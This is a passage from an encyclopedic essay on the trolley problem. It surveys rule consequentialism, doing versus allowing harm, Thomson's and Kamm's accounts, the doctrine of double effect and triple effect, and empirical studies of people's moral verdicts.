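Rule consequentialism does better here. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* traces the idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should make rules for the good of mankind but then follow them when we act. A rule that let surgeons take organs whenever they expected to save more lives would do great harm, since surgeons make mistakes and patients would be afraid to see them. Keeping one operation secret would not make it permissible, because the test is what would happen if people generally accepted the rule. A rule that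 let bystanders divert runaway trolleys would probably frighten nobody, so a rule consequentialist can approve of Switch and condemn Transplant.

The critic can now propose a rule that forbids taking organs without consent *except when the surgeon is certain that this will save more lives and that nobody will find out*. If accepting that rule would have better results, the rule consequentialist must adopt it, and after enough such exceptions, the right acts under her theory will be exactly those with the best outcomes. She can answer that people are often certain and wrong, and that patients would fear a published exception for secret operations as much as any other. That is a good answer for rules that fallible people have to learn and live by, but it doesn't explain why other surgeons' mistakes should make it wrong for *this* surgeon to operate if she isn't mistaken.

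R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) distinguishes two levels of moral reasoning. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned when young and would feel terrible about breaking. At the critical level, where they have time and good information, they use consequences to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Most consequentialists accept some version of this, because they offer their theory as a standard for right acts, not a method for making every decision. Similarly, an investor may judge investments by their returns but do best by buying an index fund instead of trying to pick winners.

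Hare argues that a well-brought-up surgeon would never seriously consider killing her patient, and that we should want surgeons to be like that. This explains our horror at the operation. But if every stipulation holds, critical thinking still favours the killing, and Hare has to say that our intuitions were not made for such a case. Someone who thinks the surgeon would wrong the young man even then will feel that Hare has conceded the point in dispute.

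### What a convinced consequentialist still has to decide

Counting deaths is a simplification, and a consequentialist has to replace it with another measure of how bad a crash is. If only pleasure and pain matter, a death is bad because of the pleasure it prevents, so the death of a healthy child is usually worse than that of a dying man. This view gives equal weight to equal amounts of pleasure rather than to each life. If what matters is satisfying people's preferences, somebody has to compare how strong different people's preferences are, and there is no agreed way to do this. Those who count several kinds of good must also weigh them against one another. None of these measures directly determines how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

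The verdict also depends on how far into the future outcomes count. Suppose one of the five on the track would later murder ten people. If every later event counts, turning the trolley was a mistake, though the bystander could not have known it. If acts are judged by expected value instead, such remote possibilities largely cancel out when the bystander knows nothing about the people involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a third option, to stop counting where somebody else's free choice or a coincidence intervenes, but nobody seems to have worked it out in detail.

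A consequentialist must also decide whether to judge single acts or general policies, and the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. A policy of always braking in lane might save the most lives over a year, because other drivers can predict what the car will do, but still result in a death in a particular crash where swerving would have been safe.

Even Taurek accepted that a policy could favor saving the greater number. He imagined a coastguard captain who can reach either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people at the south. If the islanders share the ship, they could agree beforehand that it should save as many as possible, since none knows where they will be when the volcano erupts and the policy gives each of them the best chance. But people who already live in the south would have reason to object. Rules for self-driving cars raise the same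 difficulty, because a person who walks everywhere knows in advance that she will never be the passenger.

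## Killing, letting die and redirecting a threat

The tram driver's choice and the surgeon's are equivalent if only consequences count. Foot thought they differ because of how the five would die. If the driver stays on his track, he runs over five men, whereas if the surgeon leaves the young man alone, five patients die of illnesses the surgeon did not cause.

Doing harm means bringing it about, and allowing harm means failing to prevent it. Killing and letting die are the cases in which the harm is a death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Foot later described the difference in terms of sequences of events. A person does harm by starting a sequence that leads to it, or by keeping one going that would otherwise have stopped. She allows harm by not stepping in when a sequence is already under way, or by removing something that was holding the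 sequence back.

The distinction between killing and letting die differs from the distinction between moving and keeping still. In Foot's example, an actor who stays at home spoils the play, although he does nothing. A donor who rings her lawyer to cancel a payment that would have fed a child has done something, yet she seems only to let the child die. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases, but most agree that the two distinctions do not always coincide.

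Foot linked doing and allowing to two kinds of duty, which she took from the legal writer John Salmond. Negative duties are duties not to injure people, for example by killing or robbing them, while positive duties are duties to help them, such as the duty to look after one's children. Foot stretched the second term to cover acts of charity. She thought negative duties are generally stricter. She wrote that there is surely something wrong with us for letting people in distant countries starve, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. Even a parent's duty to feed their own starving children does not permit murder to get the food.

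Her solution is to ask which duties conflict in each case:

| Case | Duty to the one | Duty to the five | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Negative | Negative | Steer towards the one |
| Scarce drug | Positive | Positive | Give it to the five |
| Judge and rioters | Negative | Positive | Do not frame the innocent man |
| Organs for transplant | Negative | Positive | Do not kill for them |
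| Hospital gas | Negative | Positive | Do not make it |

When two duties of the same kind conflict, the choice can depend on how many people are affected. But the duty not to injure normally outweighs the duty to give aid, so the driver's being allowed to steer toward one person to spare several doesn't show that the judge or the surgeon may kill one person to save several.

Foot said little about why negative duties should be stricter. Warren Quinn later argued that if others could rightly kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his own wishes would never settle anything and his body would not really be his. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this shows only that some rights must take priority, and that one could just as well favour rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard has tried to fill this gap in Quinn's argument. She argues that my body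 belongs to me only if there is a constraint against doing harm, which keeps other people from intruding on it, and a permission to allow harm, which leaves me free not to use it for their benefit.

### The bystander who only lets die

Thomson accepted that the driver would kill the five by staying on his track, even though he would be "just sitting there, doing nothing". The bystander in Switch isn't driving the trolley, so he would only let the five die if he left the switch alone, but he would kill someone if he threw it. On Foot's account, then, he should let the five die, like the surgeon. Thomson thought he may throw the switch, and if she was right, killing one person cannot always be worse than letting five die.

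Thomson also found a problem with the other half of the solution, that killing five is worse than killing one. Suppose the surgeon, overworked and careless, gave his five patients a chemical that ruined their organs. If they die, he will have killed them, so he can reduce the number of people he kills from five to one by cutting up the young man. He plainly may not do it. Thomson repairs the principle by applying it only to what a person can do here and now. The driver is choosing between running into five people and running into one, but the surgeon has already done what will kill his patients.

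Jason Hanna's examples suggest that such past acts still affect what a person should do. Someone who has poisoned a teapot should warn the one man about to drink from it, even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning. But she may not drive over an unconscious man blocking the road, even to warn five people who are about to drink the tea.

Thomson's first answer to the puzzle about the bystander, in 1976, relied on the difference between moving a danger and creating one. Suppose a nuclear missile is heading for New York, and the President can deflect it to the smaller city of Worcester. Thomson thought he may do so. But she thought he may not drop one of his own bombs on Worcester to destroy the missile, even if that were the only way to save New York and the same people would die. She proposed that a person may redistribute a threat by doing something to the threat, but not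 by doing something to a person. The bystander does something to the trolley, whereas using the man on the footbridge to stop it requires doing something to him.

Thomson thought people's claims could affect whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five. In another of her cases, the side track has been unused for ten years. The Mayor has put picnic tables on it and guaranteed hospital patients that no trolley will ever come that way. One patient is having lunch there when a trolley heads for five workmen on the main line. Thomson thought the patient's claim against the Mayor makes it wrong for the Mayor to turn the trolley. Similarly, the young man in Transplant has a claim to his organs that the five patients who need them lack. By 1985 she had found to her surprise that some people would let the Mayor turn the trolley, and she wrote that she had been "blundering around in the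 dark" in the earlier paper.

### Rights and the means of rescue

The 1985 paper gives two facts about the bystander that together explain why he may act:

1. He saves the five by making something that already threatens them threaten the one person instead.
2. The means he uses do not themselves infringe a serious right of that person.

Transplant lacks the first feature, because organ failure threatens the five patients and the surgeon does not pass it on to the young man. Thomson draws the same contrast with two hospital cases. In the first, lethal fumes from a heating system next door are heading towards a room of five patients, and she thinks we may divert them to a room with one. In the second, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the mechanism that would hold it up releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. She thinks we may not use the mechanism, because the fumes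 would be a new threat.

In Footbridge, the trolley comes to threaten the heavy man instead of the five, just as it comes to threaten the man on the side track when a bystander throws the switch. But toppling the heavy man off the bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, while turning the trolley would not wrong the man on the side track if it somehow missed him. Thomson counts everything that has to happen for the trolley to threaten the heavy man as part of the means, so toppling him still counts even if it is done by wobbling the handrail he is leaning on, which in itself wrongs nobody. Trivial rights matter less, and others told Thomson that the bystander could obviously use the nail file of the man on the side track without permission if he needed it to work the switch. She somewhat doubtfully agreed.

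Thomson did not think the bystander respects all the one man's rights. The bystander's rescue of the five kills a man who never volunteered to die for them, and so, in her view, the bystander wrongs him, though permissibly. That would account for the discomfort some people feel about turning the trolley and for their belief that the bystander doesn't have to. Thomson rejected a simpler explanation of the difference between the surgeon and the bystander, that the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not. She did so partly because of Loop, a case in which the side track leads back to the five and only the one man's body stops the trolley.

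### The third option

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson gave up the verdict that both earlier papers had tried to explain. She imagined a bystander who can do nothing and let the five die, turn the trolley to the right and kill one workman, or turn it to the left, where he himself is standing. Her argument runs like this:

1. If the bystander can save the five at the cost of his own life, he may not save them at the cost of somebody else's.
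2. Morality does not require him to give up his life for them.
3. So a bystander who has all three options and is unwilling to die must let the five die.
4. Now take away the option of turning the trolley on himself. A bystander who would have refused to pay that price still cannot decently make the workman pay it.
5. A bystander who would have paid it has no business deciding for the workman, who need not sacrifice himself either and has not agreed to.
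6. So no bystander may turn the trolley in Switch.

The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *The Trolley Non-Problem?* quotes her support for the first premise. She says that stealing someone else's money to give to Oxfam, because you don't feel like using your own, is "pretty bad", and that a bystander who sacrifices another man's life does something worse. She also went beyond the second premise, since she thought that being willing to die simply on learning that five others would live is a sign of "a serious moral defect".

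The driver is different because he will kill five people if he doesn't steer. Thomson held that he must steer towards himself if he can, and otherwise towards the one man. This restores Foot's solution, in which a person may kill one to avoid killing five, but not to avoid letting five die. To explain why so many people approve of the bystander turning the trolley, Thomson suggested that we judge a killing by how drastic an assault it involves, and turning a trolley seems less drastic than pushing a man off a bridge.

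William FitzPatrick rejects the comparison with theft. We already know that stealing is wrong except in exceptional circumstances, and wanting to keep one's own money isn't one of them. But Switch does look like an exceptional case, which is why philosophers have argued about it for so long.

In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) argues mainly against the fourth premise. Suppose I would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. Perhaps I cannot decently regard myself as entitled to blacken a stranger's toenail instead, but I still ought to do it, because otherwise five people will die. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft in his youth may be a hypocrite if he introduces conscription, but whether he should introduce it depends on the reasons for and against it. Shaver concludes that a bystander's unwillingness to make the sacrifice himself shows something about his character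 but does not settle what he may do.

Thomson could answer that people have a duty to put up with a blackened toenail but no duty to die for five strangers. On this version of her argument, I may impose a harm on someone only if I would have had a duty to bear it myself. Kamm (2013) offers a counterexample in *Who Turned the Trolley?*. I may keep a life preserver that I need, even if five other people could use it. But if I have one to spare, I may throw it to the five and let a sixth person drown, though he has no more duty to die for them than I have.

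That is only a case of letting someone die, so Kamm adds one closer to Switch. She thinks we may put a shield around the five even if we know the trolley will bounce off it towards somebody else, and even if we would not put up a shield that sent it towards us. A reader who agrees with Thomson about the switch may well reject the shield too.

Shaver points out that the fifth premise would forbid turning the trolley even without the three-option case. The premise also adds nothing new, because everyone who approved of the bystander turning the trolley already knew that the man on the side track had not agreed to die. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the trolley without the man's agreement, and that the man may send it back if he can, because one person can permissibly resist what another permissibly does.

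Given these objections, anyone who thought before 2008 that the bystander may act has little reason to change their mind because of the third option, though none of the objections proves that view.

### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

Kamm imagines a case in which the bystander can save the five by sending a second trolley to knock the first one off course, but the second will run over someone on the way. She doubts that people would accept this. If they approved of the original bystander merely because turning a trolley seems mild, they should approve here too. She argues that the difference lies in how the rescue is connected to the harm.

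In Switch, the trolley's moving away does not cause the five to be safe in the way that a medicine causes a recovery. If nothing else threatens them, its moving away simply *is* their being safe, and the one man dies as a result of that. The second trolley, by contrast, is a tool for making them safe, and the tool itself kills someone. Kamm's principle of permissible harm is roughly this:

- We may do what harms a few people if the harm results from a larger number being safe, or from something that simply amounts to their being safe.
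- We may not do it if a mere tool for saving the larger number directly causes the harm, or if harming the few is itself such a tool.

The second clause rules out Foot's hospital gas case as well as Footbridge and Transplant. The first permits some rescues that Thomson's 1985 account does not cover. Suppose the five are sitting on a large swivel table, and a bystander can turn it to move them out of the trolley's path, but their weight in the new position will start a rockslide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table. Doing so does not redirect a threat from the five, since the rocks never threatened them, but the harm results from their being safe.

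She suggests that this might matter because in the permissible cases one person takes the place of others in facing a danger, while in the impermissible ones we treat him as subordinate to them. We do this either by using him or by caring less about his life than about a device that is useful to them.

A case involving a tractor is a counterexample to the principle. Suppose a trolley and a tractor are both heading for the five. If the trolley is turned, it will press a switch that stops the tractor, then kill one person on the side track. Turning the trolley seems as acceptable here as in Switch. But the tractor is still coming when the trolley moves away, so the trolley's moving away only helps to make the five safe and does not itself amount to their being safe. The principle as stated would therefore forbid turning the trolley. Kamm accepts the counterexample and suggests that removing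 *one* of the threats to the five may be enough, as long as innocent means deal with the rest. She warns that principles of this kind usually run into further counterexamples and need revising again.

### Safety nets and respirators

All these accounts assume that we can tell killing from letting die and that the difference matters. In a well-known argument against the second assumption, James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water. He watches the boy die, and seems as bad as Smith.

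Quinn replies that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, and neither man has any justification. He compares this with the right to keep people out of one's home. The police need less justification for entering than an ordinary citizen does, but if they break in without any, they behave at least as badly as a citizen who does the same.

The line between killing and letting die is hard to draw when someone removes a barrier. A doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five new arrivals who need it seems to let him die. If a man leaps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net and his enemy pulls it away, the enemy seems to kill him. Yet both the doctor and the enemy remove something that was keeping a person alive. Foot counts this as a form of allowing harm, while Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count it as doing harm because the agent acts. The Stanford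 Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the awkward detail that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier.

Jeff McMahan counts removing a protection as letting die only if the agent provided it and it either still depends on him or has not started to work. This rule fits our judgments about the doctor and the enemy. It may give the wrong answer about a hangman who owns the trapdoor, because he provides the floor that holds the prisoner up and has to keep providing it, so opening it would count as letting die. Samuel Rickless prefers to count removing a barrier as allowing harm, and thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment about the net. He treats the gallows separately because nothing was threatening the prisoner until the hangman pulled the lever.

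In one of Kamm's cases, a trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it towards one man, or towards a machine he owns and is voluntarily using to keep five other people alive. Kamm thinks he should turn it towards the machine, although five people will then die instead of one. This makes it harder to explain why a bystander in Switch may kill one person rather than let five die. Kamm tentatively answers that the five on the machine have no right to the bystander's continued help and so no complaint if he ends it, whereas the five on the track in Switch can complain about being run over.

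A simpler case, with five people on each track, suggests that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander would be free to throw the switch or leave it, but he clearly may not throw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's conclusion that if the bystander may turn the trolley from five people towards one, he may do so despite the moral difference between killing and letting die.

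The difference between killing and letting die cannot explain all the common verdicts, even if Thomson was right in 2008 to condemn the bystander for turning the trolley. Suppose Foot's driver has no side track but can press a button that drops a heavy man from a bridge into the tram's path. He would still be choosing between killing one person and killing five, as in Driver, yet pressing the button seems to Kamm as wrong as Transplant. The distinction therefore wrongly permits the driver to press the button and, if most people are right about Switch, wrongly forbids the bystander to turn the trolley.

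Thomson's 1985 conditions fit all four standard cases only when combined. The condition about redirecting the threat would by itself permit pushing the heavy man. If only the condition about rights applied, the hospital could make its gas, since making it would wrong nobody if the fumes happened to drift elsewhere. Even together, the conditions do not explain why we may turn the swivel table. Thomson also admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting threats should be specially exempt, and Kamm leaves the deeper justification of her own principle for further work.

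## Harm intended and harm foreseen

Foot gave double effect only a minor role in 1967, but by 1985 she thought she had been wrong to dismiss the difference between direct and indirect intention as morally irrelevant. Many philosophers still regard the doctrine as the most natural explanation of the usual verdicts, because under it the morality of an act depends on what the person at the switch is trying to do as well as on what happens.

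The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. It says that a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

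1. The act is in itself good or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Switch meets all four conditions of the doctrine of double effect. Throwing a switch is morally neutral in itself. The bystander intends to save the five and does not want the man on the side track to die. His death does not help save them, since they are safe once the trolley leaves their track. On the usual view, saving five lives is a serious enough reason to accept one death.

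Footbridge may fail the first condition, because shoving a man off a bridge is hardly a morally indifferent act. A defender could avoid this problem by describing the push as moving a man a few feet to the left. The fourth condition gives the same result as in Switch, because the numbers are the same. But the push fails the second and third conditions however it is described. The trolley stops because it hits the man, so the person on the bridge uses the collision to save the five, and she intends it even if she hates doing so. The surgeon in Transplant fails these two conditions for the same reason.

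The doctrine doesn't permit every harm that a person foresees but doesn't intend. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. Defenders usually add that people must try to keep side effects small, so a bystander should shout a warning to the man on the side track if there is time. The doctrine also permits some harms that serve as a means, such as amputating a patient's leg to save his life. In traditional Catholic teaching, the ban on intentionally killing the innocent is absolute. Secular versions require only a stronger justification for an intended harm than for an equal harm that is a side effect.

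Even so, double effect cannot be the whole solution, because it would permit making the gas in Foot's hospital case. Kamm adds a case in which a bomb would stop the trolley but a flying fragment would kill a bystander. That death would also be a side effect, yet she thinks nobody may set off the bomb. A defender can reply that some other constraint forbids these acts, but then double effect explains only why killing the one is wrong in Footbridge and Transplant.

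### Using a person merely as a means

Kant's ban on treating people merely as means rules out the same two acts but arguably not the bystander's act in Switch. As a test for this, Thomson suggested in 1985 that an agent uses the one person to save the five only if he could not have saved them if that person had vanished just before he acted.

Kant's idea and double effect can lead to different conclusions when the victim consents. Suppose the heavy man on the bridge wants to die for the five but cannot climb the railing, so he freely asks the person beside him to push him. On most readings of Kant, pushing him would not use him merely as a means, though Kant's own view of suicide complicates this. The traditional form of double effect still forbids the push, because the pusher intends the harm that stops the trolley.

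The two principles also differ over harm. Double effect applies only where an act has a bad effect, whereas Kant's ban covers a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep, even if the lender never misses the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, Kant also thought that people can treat themselves merely as means, for example by lying. But both principles may depend on what the agent is thinking. The Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld takes the ban on using others merely as means to be a limit on the agent's practical reasoning.

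### The extra bit of track

Thomson devised Loop to show that the idea of using people could not solve the problem. In this case the side track loops back to the five, so a trolley turned onto it would reach them from the other direction if the man's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley would save nobody if he vanished, so by Thomson's test the bystander needs him just as the surgeon needs the young man.

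Thomson nevertheless thought the bystander may turn the trolley. She admitted that some people feel more uncomfortable with this case than with Switch, but she could not believe that an "extra bit of track" made a major moral difference. She concluded that no plausible account of using a person would explain why the surgeon acts wrongly and this bystander does not.

Other philosophers have used Loop as an argument against double effect, since the bystander appears to fail the second and third conditions exactly as the pusher does. In Thomson's version, the trolley would come round and kill the man on the side track if the five were not there to stop it. Michael Costa argued that we may turn the trolley towards the man partly because the five protect him in this way. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, therefore changes the case so that without the five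 the trolley would continue harmlessly down the main line.

A defender of double effect can deny that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop, and this position has some public support. Otsuka reports that most philosophers who have given an opinion accept the turn, but that people who took an online test by the psychologist Marc Hauser split about evenly on a case modelled on Loop. About 90 per cent of them had approved of turning the trolley in the ordinary case. Intuitions about Loop also seem unstable. The science-humour site Improbable Research quotes the philosopher S. Matthew Liao's report of an experiment in which they varied with the context.

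Thomson's remark about the track is also weaker than it looks. The extra track is only a few metres of steel, but it makes hitting the man the means of saving the others. A bystander in Switch would be glad to find the side track empty, whereas in Loop the rescue would then fail. Her style of argument can also lead to a conclusion she did not want. John Martin Fischer imagined a ramp that sends the trolley up to hit a man on a bridge, and he argued that it cannot matter morally whether a trolley goes to the right or upwards. Anyone who accepts diverting the trolley in both Loop and the ramp case has to explain why we may send it up to hit the man on the bridge but may not push him into its path.

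### Because of an effect, or in order to produce it

Kamm accepts the turn in Loop and tries to reconcile it with a revised form of double effect. She distinguishes doing something *in order that* an effect will occur from doing it *because* the effect will occur. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, illustrates the distinction with Kamm's example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they would not give the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their friends to feel indebted and help. So they give the party because their friends will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. The doctrine of triple effect treats such effects as a third kind, alongside those a person intends and those she merely foresees.

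In Loop, as Kamm describes it, the bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new problem, because the trolley would then come round and hit them from behind if the man's body did not stop it. The bystander turns the trolley because the man will be hit, and would not turn it otherwise, but he need not turn it in order to hit the man.

To support this, Kamm borrows three marks of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend a result look for ways to bring it about, try another way if the first fails, and drop plans that conflict with it. The bystander need not do any of this. If the trolley were going to jump over the man, the bystander could refuse to give it the extra push needed to hit him. The bystander could even turn the trolley and then try to pull the man clear.

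Kamm thinks the purpose the harm serves matters too. In another version of her trolley and tractor case, the turned trolley hits a man, and his body, rather than a switch, stops the tractor. She suggests that turning the trolley may be wrong here. In Loop, the man's body removes only a danger that the rescue created, whereas the tractor was coming whether or not the trolley was turned.

Liao doubts that the marks of intention are reliable. In one example, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray at a party, and you notice that it contains nuts to which he is fatally allergic, although he doesn't know this. You pass it to him. You intend his death even though you never looked for a way to kill him and won't try anything else if he decides not to eat the nuts.

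Liao also thinks it implausible that the bystander's aim is to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*. It would be just as lethal from behind, so surely he wants to stop it from hitting them at all, which he can do only if it hits the man. Otsuka similarly argues that if we leave out the fact that the trolley will hit the man, turning it does not reduce the danger to the five. This is a serious problem for Kamm, because a party would still have been fun without any help afterwards, whereas turning the trolley onto an empty loop would delay the five's deaths by only a few moments.

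Even if the distinction applies to Loop, it may not matter morally. Liao imagines that you invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant because he is sure to insist on paying. You arrange the dinner to enjoy his company, not to get his money, yet you still seem to take advantage of him.

### What exactly does the pusher intend?

Under the doctrine of double effect, the person who pushes the man off the footbridge acts wrongly because she intends harm. She could deny intending harm, since she only needs his body to block the trolley. If he got up unhurt afterwards, she would be overjoyed, and the five would be just as safe. A commander who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender could likewise say that he only needs them to look dead until the war is over.

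Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot raised it in 1967 with a story about explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man who is stuck in the only exit. They have a stick of dynamite, and if they used it they might say that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought this ridiculous, but she saw that the doctrine needs a criterion for when an effect is too close to what a person aims at to count as a side effect. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp open *Quinn on Double Effect* with a Talmudic saying to similar effect, that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

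If people intend only what is strictly necessary for their plans, the traditional doctrine of double effect becomes "limitlessly permissive", McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. A broader criterion for intention may rule out acts that the doctrine was supposed to permit. If blowing up the man in the cave includes intending his death, a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's womb may also have to intend the death of the foetus, which Catholic writers deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has clearly resolved this problem.

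Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids this problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because doing so serves the agent's purpose. If that involvement harms the victim, it is harmful direct agency, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. The pusher wants the man to be in the trolley's way, which is enough to make the agency direct. The same is true of the explorers, who want to do something to the fat man's body, and the commander, who wants to do something to the civilians. The bystander in Switch wants nothing from the man on the side track, so he harms him only indirectly.

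Quinn thinks direct agency is worse because it involves an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes, an idea close to Kant's. He holds that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it, so, as Liao points out, it can sometimes be permissible. But this alone does not justify the usual verdict on Loop, because the benefit there is the same as in Footbridge, five lives for one.

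Some acts of direct agency seem clearly acceptable. Most people admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, using his own body to shield his comrades. Quinn could say that nobody presumes upon a volunteer, which would also explain why we would condemn another soldier for shoving him onto the grenade. In *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, Reibetanz (1998) objects that people can do some of the things the doctrine is supposed to permit for the same reasons Quinn finds offensive. If those reasons make an act wrong, the doctrine forbids too much. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless still build on Quinn's distinction in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, but they claim only that, other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency.

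Relying on the distinction between intended and foreseen harm also risks circular reasoning. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about an effect intentionally when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. We may be inclined to say he intended the workman's death, even though it does no more to save the flower than the one man's death does to save the five in Switch. If we call a death intended because we already think the act is wrong, we cannot then explain why the act is wrong by saying the death was intended.

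### Do intentions make acts wrong?

Thomson had a more basic objection. Suppose a dying patient in terrible pain asks for the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him, and his doctor dislikes him and looks forward to his death. Her attitude makes her a worse person, but Thomson found it absurd to conclude that she may not give him the drug and that he must suffer until a kinder colleague comes on duty. Kamm describes a similar case in which a driver seems to act permissibly when he turns his trolley away from five people, even though he does so only because his enemy is on the other track.

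T. M. Scanlon develops the objection in *Intention and Permissibility*, a symposium with Jonathan Dancy. He imagines a military commander asking the prime minister whether it is permissible to raid a munitions factory when the raid will kill nearby civilians and probably weaken support for the war. It would be strange for the prime minister to reply that the answer depends on which of these results the commander intends. The raid's permissibility depends on whether the factory is a legitimate target and whether the expected deaths are proportionate to its importance.

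Scanlon argues that we confuse using a moral principle to decide what to do with using it afterwards to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose a patient will die without a drug that his hospital has in stock, and his organs could then save five others. The doctor may not withhold the drug. Scanlon's explanation is that she has a duty to treat him, and other people's need for his organs is not a valid exception to it. Another explanation is that she would be intending his death. For Scanlon, that intention would show where her reasoning went wrong, but withholding the drug would be wrong because it breached her duty.

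This explains the hospital cases well, though Scanlon doesn't claim to have shown that intentions never matter. He grants that a friend who secretly intends to run against you in an election would be wrong to let you go on describing your strategy, but he thinks this is because you are confiding in her on a false assumption. He also admits that Loop is a problem for his approach, because a rule that the benefits of injuring someone can never justify injuring him would forbid turning the trolley, which many people accept.

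FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that Thomson misunderstands the doctrine. He distinguishes types of act from particular instances, so the doctrine need not make permissibility depend on the character of the person acting. Giving a dying man a painkiller he wants, in order to relieve his pain, is a type of act with a good justification, and that justification is available even if the doctor on duty has other reasons. No such justification is available to the person on the footbridge, because every plan that would save the five by pushing the man includes having the trolley hit him.

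Defenders can also point out that an intention affects what a person does next. If the factory workers' families leave town the day before the raid, a commander who wants to destroy the factory will go ahead with relief, while one who wants to kill civilians will look for them. Scanlon could answer that the search would be a separate act, wrong for its own reasons. His objection is strongest where two people do exactly the same thing throughout. Moschella reports that Uwe Steinhoff sees no difference in permissibility when only the intention differs. One reason to keep the doctrine is that, as McMahan (2009) notes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, many moral beliefs that have been fairly stable across times and cultures seem to presuppose that intentions can affect permissibility.

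To apply double effect, we have to know why a person acted, or at least what purpose could justify the act. A film of the event would look the same for Kamm's vengeful driver as for one who wanted to save the five, and the number of deaths would be the same too. We can ask a driver what he was trying to do, but it is less clear whom to ask about a car. Even an honest answer may not be enough in Loop. If the driver says, "I turned it because I knew the man would stop it", we still need to know whether using the man's body to stop the trolley was part of the plan or, as Kamm would have it, only a condition for going ahead.

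## Whether people's verdicts on the cases are evidence

Foot gave double effect a smaller role because it would permit a hospital to make poisonous gas, and Kamm revised her own principle because of a case involving a tractor. Both changed a principle because it conflicted with a case verdict, a person's immediate judgment that an act in a described case is permissible or not. This makes sense only if case verdicts are evidence about right and wrong. Since 2001, psychologists have studied what produces these verdicts, and some of their results raise doubts about using them as evidence.

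### How philosophers and other people answer

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. Two questions asked what one *ought* to do in Switch and Footbridge:

| Case | Sacrifice the one | Don't | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 63.4% | 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Footbridge | 22.0% | 56.0% | 22.0% |

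The word "ought" may explain some of the other answers. Thomson thought in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to, and a philosopher who agrees cannot comfortably choose either option. More than one philosopher in five would push the man, a larger minority than textbooks usually suggest. About the same share, 21.4 per cent, favoured consequentialism and no rival theory, though they were not necessarily the same people. Half of the respondents counted "intuition-based philosophy" among the most useful ways of doing philosophy, and 29 per cent rejected it.

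Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 members of the public in 42 countries. In every country, approval of the sacrifice was highest in Switch, lower in Loop and lowest in Footbridge, although the levels varied considerably. The ordering is therefore not limited to American undergraduates or people who have read Thomson. But agreement alone doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since people everywhere also see some of the same optical illusions.

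### Why pushing seems worse

Joshua Greene and colleagues published the first brain-imaging study of the subject in 2001. They scanned eighteen people, in two groups of nine, as they responded to sixty dilemmas. Some were "personal", like Footbridge, some "impersonal", like Switch, and some had nothing to do with morality. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and areas associated with working memory were less active. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

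Greene developed these results into the dual-process theory of moral judgment. On this theory, automatic emotional responses produce characteristically deontological verdicts, such as the verdict that pushing is wrong, while slower, controlled reasoning produces characteristically consequentialist ones.

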